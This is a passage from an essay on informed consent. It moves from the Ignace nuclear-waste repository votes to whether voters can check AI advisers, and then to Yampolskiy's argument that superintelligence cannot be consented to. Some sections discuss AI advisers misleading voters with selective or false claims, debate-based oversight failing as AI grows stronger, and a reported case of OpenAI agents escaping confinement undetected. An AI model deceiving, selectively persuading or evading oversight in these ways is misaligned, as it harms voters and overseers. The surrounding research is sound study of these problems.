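| No | 133 | 1,526 |
| Payment for refusing | $5 million | $4 million |
| Payment if willing but not chosen | $8 million | $8 million |
| Payment if chosen | Nearly $170 million by 2105 | $418 million over 138 years |

The Ignace count comes from the *Ignace Willingness Study Final Report* (2024) by With Chéla Inc., the consultants who ran the vote. The South Bruce count comes from ANS's *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository*. Another 12 people in Ignace abstained. Yes voters made up 77 per cent of those who voted in Ignace, but slightly less than half of the estimated 1,035 people who could have voted. The council then unanimously declared the township willing in July.

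The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in the autumn. Its chief, Clayton Wetelainen, said the share in favour was higher than in Ignace, according to Food Industry Network's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation votes to move forward with potential nuclear waste*. NWMO announced its choice on 28 November. Saugeen Ojibway Nation, the First Nation in the other area, had not yet decided whether it was willing to host the site.

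### What the two hosts agreed to

NWMO credited its choice partly to local people "confirming their willingness to host the project" (Sarnia News Today, *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository*, 2024). Ten days earlier, the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) had written that its yes vote "does not signify approval of the project" and meant only that the Nation would enter the next phase of technical and environmental assessment. The Nation published this account of its consent in plain English before NWMO acted on it, whereas historians had to reconstruct what the chiefs at Waitangi thought they had accepted.

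Ignace gave up much more. Its agreement with NWMO, published by the Township of Ignace, defines only one way for the township to withdraw, which is to give notice after the vote that it is unwilling. Once it had declared itself willing, it had to support the project. It may not publicly state that it opposes the repository, or back a resident who asks regulators to refuse a licence. It can still tell regulators what it reasonably believes to be true, including criticism. It also gave up any further compensation connected with the project. NWMO, by contrast, may abandon the site, and would then owe the township at most $6.6 million.

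NWMO may also add fuel from sources outside the original list, such as reactors that nobody has yet applied to build. It must notify the township, consider its comments and obtain any necessary licence, but it does not need the township's permission. Ignace's permission is easier to extend than to withdraw, which is the opposite of Smith and Sisti's rule for touch during psychedelic therapy.

### The review in 2026

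NWMO expected the regulatory process to take seven to ten years. The Fort Frances Times' *Guidelines in place to state impacts of nuclear waste site* reported that by July 2026 federal officials had set out what NWMO's impact statement must cover. Ignace's consultants also continued their work, filing a peer review with the regulators in April.

Hutka (2026) reports in *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project* that the federal government gave notice in September that it might designate the repository a project of national interest, which could speed up approval. The council of Dryden, a nearby city, asked the government to refuse the designation, and other opponents called for a full review. The public can comment until 15 January 2027.

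The proposal matters for consent because Wabigoon Lake's members voted to explore the project through a "rigorous regulatory process". If the government shortened that process, it would change one of the conditions under which they agreed.

nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that Canada's nuclear regulator had no expanded duty to consult the Kebaowek First Nation over a different waste facility, near Chalk River. Because of this ruling, First Nations near Ignace that object to the repository may find it harder to argue in court that officials owed them more consultation.

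### Did the money buy the answer?

Critics of payments like these worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people accept a risk they would otherwise think unreasonable. Ignace was vulnerable to this. Residents told the consultants that the railway, the mines and the forestry industry had each brought prosperity and then declined, and many who favoured the repository hoped it would revive the town.

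The promised total comes to roughly $2,000 a year for each eligible voter, although the money goes to the township. South Bruce, with 5,800 residents, stood to receive about $500 a year per resident, and its voters split almost evenly. We would expect this difference if money had some influence, but the towns differ in too many ways for it to show that money decided the result.

NWMO replies that any community that accepts the project has a right to benefit from it. This is a good reply, since the host would otherwise carry a national burden for nothing. South Bruce's mayor urged residents "not to get caught up in the money" and to put safety first, according to CTV News' *'Just the first step': South Bruce signs nuclear waste hosting agreement*. Poverty does not make people incompetent to decide, either. Like Villiger's depressed patients, residents of a declining town may have a sound reason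 to want a change.

The payment for refusing is the most useful part of the design. A town could spend years in the process, vote no and still receive several million dollars. That makes refusal easier, although $5 million is small compared with $170 million.

The payments that follow a yes are more troubling. Ignace receives $4 million when NWMO submits its final impact statement and its first licence application, $6 million when the regulator grants a construction licence, and another $6 million with the operating licence. The Township of Ignace (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had received a separate lump sum of $10 million. The township now profits each time the project advances, so its advisers work for a client with an interest in approval. Their advice was a better check before the vote, when Ignace could still be paid for saying no.

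### Who did the teaching

Before the vote, 594 of the 660 people who had registered said they were ready and felt informed enough to choose. Another 34 said they were not ready, and all but one of them voted anyway. These figures are self-reported, and the study of Argentine patients showed that self-reports are a poor measure of knowledge. When the consultants went door to door in 2024, more than a decade after the search began, they also met residents who had never heard of the project.

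Much of what residents knew came from NWMO. The consultants interviewed 72 volunteers, most of them in favour. The volunteers often mentioned NWMO's staff, its tours and its Learn More Centre on Ignace's main street. One said a talk by an NWMO safety specialist had "pretty well sealed it". Another said that people must at some point "have faith in the people who know what they're doing".

The environmental coalition Northwatch anticipated this problem. In 2011 it held its own workshops in the interested towns, including Ignace. Its spokesperson, Brennain Lloyd, argued that communities needed independent information from more than one source, according to The Algoma News' *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (2026). But the Wawa session was a two-hour event in a motel, and a group that visits for an evening cannot easily compete with an organisation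 that has an office in town.

NWMO did pay for outside advice, and residents said its staff answered hard questions or came back later with an answer. Some residents also trusted relatives who worked in science or engineering. The consultants also describe a public debate in April 2024 between two residents who supported the project and two outsiders who opposed it. About a dozen residents complained afterwards that the outsiders had treated them as too uneducated to decide for themselves, and people who feel insulted by independent critics get little help from them.

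Social pressure made discussion harder. Some supporters kept quiet to avoid arguments, and some open opponents were humiliated in person and online. Residents could vote privately, which protected their choice, but they may have heard less from one another than they needed to.

### People without a vote

The repository is about 43 kilometres from Ignace. Arts Incubator, a local group that has collected objections, points out that the small communities of Dyment and Borups Corners are only 10 to 13 kilometres from the site. They have no municipal government and had no say as hosts. According to public comments that Arts Incubator summarises, several First Nations in the surrounding Treaty 3 territory were also left out. NWMO's plan gave neighbours funding to take part and a chance to raise concerns, but not a right to refuse.

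Nobody can ask the people who will live there in 500 years for their consent. NWMO argues that leaving them the waste without a plan would be unfair. Millions of bundles of used fuel already exist, so every available choice, including keeping them in surface storage, imposes something on people who have not agreed to it. People alive today can leave part of the decision to later generations. NWMO intends to keep the fuel retrievable until a later society chooses to close the repository. That society would have better evidence about the site and could still change the plan.

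### Using experts without becoming one

Residents of Ignace could give meaningful consent without mastering hydrogeology because the township could hire someone who understood it, compare that person's opinion with NWMO's, and withdraw if the answers were poor. The interviews suggest that many residents trusted NWMO and did not use these protections themselves. The process still protected them, because a council with its own consultants could press NWMO on their behalf, and NWMO knew that the town could say no.

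Several conditions made this possible:

- The communities, and not only NWMO, could choose experts.
- Several groups could examine the same project, including NWMO's scientists, the towns' consultants, federal regulators and environmental campaigners. NWMO paid for some of this work, but not all of it.
- The experts were human. A geologist working for a town has much the same training and abilities as one working for NWMO, so she can follow the other's reasoning and find a mistake in it. She also has a reputation to lose.
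- NWMO promised to publish its site studies, so that outsiders could check them.
- The fuel was already in licensed storage, and communities could take years over the decision.
- A community that refused could go on much as before.

NWMO designed this process for burying nuclear waste, and neither its plan nor its critics' objections concern AI. A public body planning a vote on digital minds could still copy much of it by proceeding in stages, publishing its evidence, paying for advisers chosen by the voters' representatives, and making sure nobody loses money by voting no. It would have more trouble providing human experts who can follow the reasoning of an AI more capable than they are.

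Refusal would also protect voters less in an AI transition than it would have in South Bruce. If South Bruce had voted no, the fuel could still have gone to Ignace, but an electorate that rejected a division of resources could not move the AI transition elsewhere.

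## AI advisers and whether people can check their advice

Ignace's council could hire a geologist to check NWMO's studies, but voters deciding about digital minds may have no comparable expert to hire. If the best advice comes from an AI more capable than any human expert, anyone who might check it for the voters is a layperson too.

Laypeople have always faced a milder form of this problem. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree about something she cannot judge for herself. He thought she could still have good grounds for believing one of them. She might consider their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what people who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

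### Goldman's evidence and a superior adviser

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other changes the subject. Goldman warned that a smooth manner can mislead her, because a well-coached witness may sound better informed than he is. Manner is even weaker evidence when the adviser is an AI. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that people who speak fluently about a hard subject have usually thought about it, whereas a language model states falsehoods as fluently as truths. He calls such features "honest non-signals", because the fluency is real but does not indicate what it would in a human. He hypothesises that they get past the wariness people normally feel towards unfamiliar sources, but allows that people might learn to be warier, as they did with advertising.

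Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Likewise, a voter who asks a thousand copies of one model learns no more than she would from asking one. Asking models from different companies would be better, but they may have learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so they could all make the same mistake, and counting how many agreed would not reveal it.

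The novice can also turn to people whose job is to assess experts, such as examiners and licensing boards. AI has assessors too, including the evaluation group METR. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support this argument.

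The review concerned catastrophes, and an AI could be safe in that sense and still give poor advice. Voters would also want to know whether their adviser had aims of its own. They could not see a company's unpublished material, so they would have to rely on assessors, who depend partly on what the company shares with them. The assessors might not recognise a bad argument for trusting an adviser far more capable than they are.

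An expert's interests are sometimes easy to see. Te Kēmara knew that Henry Williams had bought Māori land and so might want the treaty signed. An AI adviser owns no land and earns no commission, and Maynard thinks this apparent lack of self-interest removes one of the main things that make people sceptical, even though the company behind the AI may have a great deal at stake. A vote on digital minds would add an unusual conflict of interest, because the adviser might belong to the group that stands to gain.

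Track records look like the most promising evidence. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. An AI could build a much longer record than any human expert by predicting things like next month's prices or the results of medical tests. But a voter would need advice about a transition that has never happened before, and success at short-term forecasting may not carry over. An adviser with aims of its own could also be accurate on everything people can check and still mislead them about the settlement.

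### When deferring is reasonable

People can rely on someone else's knowledge and still give valid consent, as patients do when they agree to heart surgery. So they need not ignore an AI that knows more than they do.

Some philosophers argue that a person who recognises a more reliable authority should replace her own reasons with its verdict, because giving any weight to her own opinion will tend to make her less accurate. Lange (2025) rejects this argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, though he sees its appeal when an AI outperforms every human. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and its output shows no hesitation to warn them when it has not. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with an unexplained output is also left without reasons for her conclusion.

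Lange would have people treat the output of a proven AI as strong evidence and add it to their own. By default they should defer, but they should withhold or revisit that deference if:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- they have reasons of their own that the AI probably did not consider.

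By this standard, few current systems have earned deference. Narrow systems come closest, such as programs for reading medical scans that have gone through rigorous clinical testing. A voter who applied Lange's list to advice about digital minds would probably find that the adviser fails the first item, because no AI could yet have proved reliable at predicting the results of such a settlement. She would also have her own reasons to add, since she knows some things about her values that the adviser may not.

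The list's weakness is that someone has to notice when an item applies. If voters learn about an adviser's errors mainly from other AI systems, they are relying on AI even to decide whether to defer to the adviser.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, describes a further problem that would arise if AI became far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, once convincing arguments for false conclusions are common, finding an argument convincing is a much weaker reason to believe it. This would affect honest advisers too, because voters could not tell whether an excellent case for a settlement was sound from how convincing it was. Researchers have begun to gather evidence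 on whether AI will be extremely persuasive and whether it will be reliably truthful.

### What makes AI persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models. They told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared them with people who had no such conversation.

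Tailoring an AI's message to each listener, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average to the shift in opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade, and telling it to use facts and evidence, made more difference. Opinions shifted by 10.6 points when the researchers told the model to use facts, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Models tended to persuade more when they made a larger number of checkable claims.

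The claims also became less accurate. Across the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were broadly accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the share was 62 per cent when the researchers asked for facts and 78 per cent when they asked for something else. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since one model made more inaccurate claims when the researchers told it to make things up but was no more persuasive.

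Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group.

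Speed seems to explain most of the gap. A human debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Listeners were very poor at detecting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The rheumatology patients in Argentina had overrated their knowledge of a study that someone had explained to them, whereas these listeners could feel well informed by false claims. A voter's sense of being informed would be no better evidence that the voter is informed.

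Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion that AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about people's long-term opinions but worrying for a single vote on a permanent settlement. If people voted in the week they talked to a persuasive AI, the settlement would remain in force after most of the AI's effect on their opinions had worn off.

Researchers told the AI in these experiments to take a side, while a voter's adviser might be told to be neutral. The participants were also paid to read and reply for several minutes, and few political campaigns can expect that much attention. But a voter who chose to consult an adviser about a complicated settlement might well talk to it for hours.

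### Advice without reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons or just to its recommendation. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by AI. Some thought it came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both equally. In the second, 490 people first asked an AI adviser other questions. Half of them got useless answers, such as a suggestion to handle lazy teammates with daily interpretive dance. This half rated their adviser much less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. So people can judge an adviser's track record sensibly and then fail to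 use that judgment. This is discouraging because track records are Goldman's most promising kind of evidence.

In the third experiment, the AI always recommended the selfish option to the 663 participants, but it gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones (such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated). Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about seven points towards the generous option on a 100-point scale. Landes and his co-authors conclude that people defer whenever advice "seems good enough" and contains no obvious warning sign.

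The result may partly reflect the choice of dilemma. The reason to prefer $300 to $200 is obvious, so participants who read no reasons could easily supply their own. People are also less likely to think hard about a laptop than about the future of their society. The finding seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which making more claims persuaded people more. But Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether listeners weighed the extra claims or just took their number as a sign of a strong case. If listeners relied on the number, both sets of experiments suggest that people check AI advice rather lightly.

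### When a true argument can leave someone less free

Consent also has to be voluntary, and people usually distinguish persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence works through reasons. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna uses a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another if he changes her mind intentionally and only by giving her reasons, and she changes it because she recognises some of those reasons. Frightening her with an invented threat or wearing her down until she agreed would not count.

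The definition sets conditions for the listener as well as the speaker. If she would have followed the recommendation without being given any reasons, as many of Landes's participants apparently did, the adviser has not rationally persuaded her, however good the reasons were. She may have deferred to the adviser without being manipulated.

A strong argument does not in itself make anyone less free. Someone who follows the proof that there is no largest prime number cannot help believing it, and nobody thinks this violates her autonomy. Her belief depends on whether the proof is sound, as far as she can judge, because she would have rejected it if she had found a mistake. When people cannot tell an adviser's true claims from its false ones, their beliefs depend much more on what the adviser chooses to present.

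For that reason, an adviser that has decided on the answer beforehand can undermine consent using only true statements. Suppose an AI knows ten thousand facts about a proposed settlement and tells a voter the forty most likely to make her say yes. Like Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, it has left out facts that might have changed her decision. If the AI could have persuaded her to say no with forty other facts, then whoever instructed it has had more influence on her vote than she has.

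The quantity of facts can have a similar effect, because even an honest adviser might give a voter so many relevant facts so quickly that she agrees only because she cannot think of a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may have left listeners less opportunity to question its claims. It helps if the voter can leave the conversation, ask for the best argument on the other side and come back next week. She is then in much the same position as a juror who has heard two good lawyers, and people generally accept that such a juror's verdict is voluntary.

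### Unknown futures that look like calculated risks

An AI adviser can also mislead people about how much anyone could know. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean making a deliberate, life-changing choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes cases where people seem to make such a choice, but AI has already determined which futures look realistic or desirable and made them appear more certain than they are.

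Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, in southern China, who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them and claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

Falsehoods misled the guard, and Ji calls his case extreme. Ji worries more generally about accurate predictions. An AI might correctly estimate a student's chance of getting a job in computing without being able to describe what it would mean to become the person who has that job. Ji argues that a score or a percentage can make this uncertainty look like the ordinary kind, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their odds.

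A voter could face the same problem if an adviser told her that people like her had an 83 per cent chance of being satisfied under a proposed settlement. Even if the figure were right, she could not tell from it whether the satisfied people had kept her values or acquired new ones, and that difference matters a great deal in Pettigrew's model.

Ji proposes three duties for AI systems and the institutions that use them. "Existential honesty" means saying what a prediction cannot settle and which values it assumes. "Ecological rationality" means fitting advice to people's circumstances, because a poorer person may get no other guidance, while a well-connected person has many other opinions to draw on. "Counterfactual reparation" means keeping records of the assumptions behind advice and giving people a second chance when it fails.

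Ji does not measure how often the illusion occurs, and human advisers also express confidence they have not earned. An AI might be better than most doctors or politicians at saying "nobody knows". The honesty requirement therefore seems achievable, and someone could test it by asking voters afterwards which parts of a forecast nobody could predict. Reparation is much harder. An adviser can help a student change course after a bad career choice, but voters who irreversibly gave up a share of resources might have no second chance.

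### The case for optimism

Optimists can point out that people already have a poor understanding of what they consent to. In the trials that Tam and colleagues reviewed, barely half of participants understood randomisation. An AI could explain it to each of them in their own language, as many times as they liked, and ask them to explain it back. It could do the same for every voter. *RESPECT*, which describes a conversational AI system for research consent, raises the possibility that the system could also help people who defer to authority or want to seem like model participants. They might find it easier to ask a chatbot a basic question than to ask a busy doctor.

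There is some evidence that AI can help people understand what they are consenting to. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues involving coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask an early GPT model questions understood the risks significantly better than those who got the usual explanation from a doctor, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. In a smaller simulation that the review also covers, 71 per cent of participants felt informed enough to decide after talking to GPT-4, although only 57 per cent would recommend the process.

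Other results are weaker. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that more than 80 per cent of people surveyed said AI summaries of consent forms for cancer trials had improved their understanding. But this was their own assessment, and the model made errors when it went beyond the original text. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 simplified forms from 15 medical centres, lowering their median reading level from that of a university student to that of someone about 14 years old. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers thought the simplified forms described the risks less well. None of the studies in that group showed that patients understood more.

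Laypeople may not notice what is lost when AI simplifies a consent form. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* found that medical professionals were generally more critical of AI-simplified forms than other readers were. Chatbots have also neglected the most useful step, which is checking whether the user has understood. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* tested several chatbots on cancer surgery, and only one answer, from ChatGPT, made any attempt to do this.

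These faults look fixable. Much of the research used models now several generations old, and developers can instruct a chatbot to check comprehension. AI could also have caught the mistranslation at Waitangi by translating the Māori text back into English in seconds. People misunderstand so much at present that good AI advice could plausibly make voters better informed about the terms of a settlement than any large electorate has been about anything.

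The optimistic case is weaker for forecasts. When a chatbot explains angiography, a cardiologist can correct it because cardiologists already know the subject. But no human knows the right answer when an AI predicts how a society with digital minds will develop. So voters might understand exactly which claims they were giving up, and whether they could take them back, but still depend on unchecked advice about what those claims would be worth.

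### Ways to check an adviser

The most studied remedy is to give people two advisers who disagree. AI safety researchers call this "debate". Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the consultant than with two debaters. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

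*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports newer experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Hearing a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a useful improvement that still left them wrong more than two times in five. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. When less capable AI models acted as judges, debate sometimes improved their accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Having a simpler, more trusted AI judge the debate on the voters' behalf would therefore be risky.

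Debate may also become less reliable as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four methods of supervising a stronger AI with a weaker one. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the two AIs, but every method failed more often as the supervised AI grew stronger. Researchers can score these experiments because they know the right answer, and one of the debaters is usually defending it. But two AIs debating a settlement with digital minds might both be wrong.

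Voters could reduce that risk by using advisers trained by different parties, preferably ones with opposing interests, as Bishop Pompallier and the British missionaries had at Waitangi. But companies that compete for customers may still want the same outcome from a vote on digital minds, and their models may share blind spots from similar training. There may also be few companies to choose from. McKenna worries that a small number of powerful actors could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss public questions. A voter who consulted ten advisers might then hear variations on arguments that two or three companies had allowed.

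A public body could also keep a record of each adviser's accuracy. For several years before a vote, it could require advisers to publish forecasts that people could later check, such as how many jobs would disappear in a region or how many digital minds would be running by a certain date. This would be worth doing even if the forecasts revealed little about the distant future, because an adviser that is often wrong about next year should not guide a permanent decision. The public body could then remove the advisers that did badly before voters consulted them. Publishing the records would not be enough if voters behaved like Landes's participants, who kept following an adviser they had rated as poor.

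Finally, voters could spend some time away from AI before deciding. They could meet in groups with human facilitators and try to explain the proposal to one another, and the vote could take place a few months after the last AI-assisted discussion. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that most of a persuasive conversation's effect on their opinions would have faded by then. Voters would probably also have forgotten some of what good advisers taught them, so they would need written records to consult.

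Time away from AI also helps people only if they can still reason about the subject without it. Lange warns that experts who defer to AI too readily may lose the skills they need to challenge it. If economists and lawyers had relied on AI for a decade before the vote, voters who asked them for a human opinion might instead get advice the experts half remembered from AI.

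## The argument that building superintelligence is an experiment without consent

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of advice could make people's consent to it informed. Better advisers might still help voters judge a proposal that humans could in principle understand.

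He made the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. The blogger shanzson, in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, quotes the exchange. Bartlett said he would not drink from a cup that had a 1 per cent chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy replied that superintelligence was worse, because it would kill everyone and not only the drinker, and added, "You don't get to make that choice for us." Put as numbered steps, with the unstated ones filled in, his argument is:

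1. An experiment on people is ethical only if they consent to it.
2. People can consent only if they comprehend what they are consenting to.
3. Building superintelligence is an experiment on everyone alive.
4. Nobody can explain or predict superintelligent systems.
5. So nobody can comprehend what they would be consenting to.
6. So nobody can consent, and the experiment "can never be run ethically".

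Yampolskiy's argument goes further than the complaint that AI companies have not asked anyone for consent. If he is right, even unanimous agreement would not be informed consent.

The argument also differs from his better-known one about control. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of one of his books, reports his warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled. Even with that proof, people might still not understand what a controlled superintelligence would do to their lives.

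### What nobody could explain or predict

Yampolskiy defends the fourth premise in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even when they know its goals. To prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, he supposes that a person could accurately predict its decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so she cannot predict its decisions.

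The proof does not establish enough to support the argument. A beginner at chess cannot predict the best program's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that it will beat her. Similarly, people might foresee some results of a superintelligence's decisions without foreseeing the decisions themselves. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions could be better than random, though he expects them to be worst for superintelligence in unfamiliar areas. He himself confidently predicts that humans would lose control.

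His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give. One of his reasons is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with vastly more. But people understand many things without tracking every detail, as when an economist explains a recession without knowing what each shopper bought.

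The standard in both arguments is very high. Yampolskiy's formal definitions concern explanations that are "100% accurate" and people who understand them completely. Consent requires only substantial understanding, so the fifth step follows from the fourth only if people would lack even that.

One of his examples makes that more plausible. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he described a program that schedules flights. Its testers can list the likely mistakes, such as booking a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody could write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it would invent.

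Disclosure depends on a list of known risks. Canterbury's surgeon could have warned him about paralysis because surgeons already knew that the operation sometimes caused it. With superintelligence, some of the most important risks might be missing from the list. Roman Yampolskiy says on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that squirrels planning to kill humans would never consider the methods humans could think of.

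### Options that nobody could describe

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the fifth step better support by arguing that a superintelligence would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that do not fit human concepts well. He cannot give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. The landowner in 1700 had no concept of radio, but later generations learned what it was. Conitzer thinks humans might never understand some of a superintelligence's options, however long they studied them.

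He therefore imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and he writes short memoirs by those humans. In one, the humans get such great satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to be speared. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but nobody could explain an anteater farm to them, even afterwards.

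In other memoirs, the ants' servants work under tighter limits, and a fungus or some other disease threatens the colonies.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study freely, but help only with familiar tasks | They identify the fungus and go on building bridges and killing predators while colonies collapse |
| Give the ants information, but not act | They can tell ants where food is, but cannot explain infectious disease |
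| Act, but only in ways ants would recognise | They steer infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They guard the ants against new diseases and spread through the galaxy on behalf of ants who do not know what a planet is |

Conitzer is writing about how to direct a superintelligence, not about consent. But the third rule is close to what a strict consent standard would require, which is that an AI may do only what people can understand. The ants' losses show the risk of such a limit, since people might lose a cure that they could not understand. They could still understand that trade-off, at least roughly, and decide whether they wanted the limit.

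In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because ants that could understand physics would be very different creatures.

The comparison with ants is too pessimistic about consent, because a person, unlike an ant, can understand a warning about unknown dangers, such as "this may change your life in ways that nobody can describe, and you may not be able to reverse it". She then knows that she does not know what will happen, which is what Keren and Lev ask of her.

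The gap between people and AI might also be smaller than the gap between ants and people. Conitzer considers whether AI might understand each subject only about as well as a gifted human could after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He is sceptical, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

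Another possibility is that AI will far surpass humans but be unable to know what being human is like. It would resemble Mary in her black-and-white room, and people would know something that it could not work out alone. It would then need to ask them what they wanted, if they had some way to tell it.

### Agreeing to an unknown outcome

Volunteers in a first-in-human trial take a drug that researchers have tested only in laboratories and on animals, so nobody can tell them what it will do. The usual view is that they can still consent, provided they understand that they are the first to take it, what might go wrong and how little anyone knows. If that understanding is enough for consent to a drug trial, Yampolskiy's second premise does not rule out consent to superintelligence.

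First-in-human trials can go badly wrong. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, one shortly after another. All six became critically ill within hours, although they survived. European regulators later advised researchers to leave time between dosing the first participant and the next, so that they could stop if the first reacted badly. Even volunteers who understood their consent forms perfectly would have relied on the researchers to run the trial sensibly.

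With superintelligence, there might be no chance to stop after the first bad reaction. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, but that people get only one chance with a risk to everyone's existence. In 2020 he wrote that any path people chose should have an "undo" button, and that some of the plans under discussion lacked one.

He also thinks the danger could begin during testing, before developers decide whether to release a system. On The Great Simplification he described a recent incident in which, by his account, thousands of OpenAI agents worked together for four months to break out of confinement and went undetected for months. If testing itself is dangerous, people would have to consent before the tests, when they would know least about the system.

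The range of outcomes is also much wider. A drug trial volunteer risks her own health and life, whereas Yampolskiy's worst cases include human extinction and suffering so severe that people would rather be dead. A voter can understand these outcomes, but nobody can give her reliable odds. Fridman said that the engineers he talks to usually put the chance of AI killing everyone at 1 to 20 per cent, while Yampolskiy puts it above 99 per cent. He says that his figure expresses his belief that controlling superintelligence is impossible, much as someone might put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero, so it is not a measurement of the risk.

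A commenter on shanzson's post objected that a superintelligence that can kill people will not necessarily do so. This matters for deciding whether to build one, but the risk would be material even if the commenter is right. An honest disclosure would have to include this disagreement.

Voters could also understand how much control they were handing over. Yampolskiy illustrates this in his 2020 paper with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

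- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
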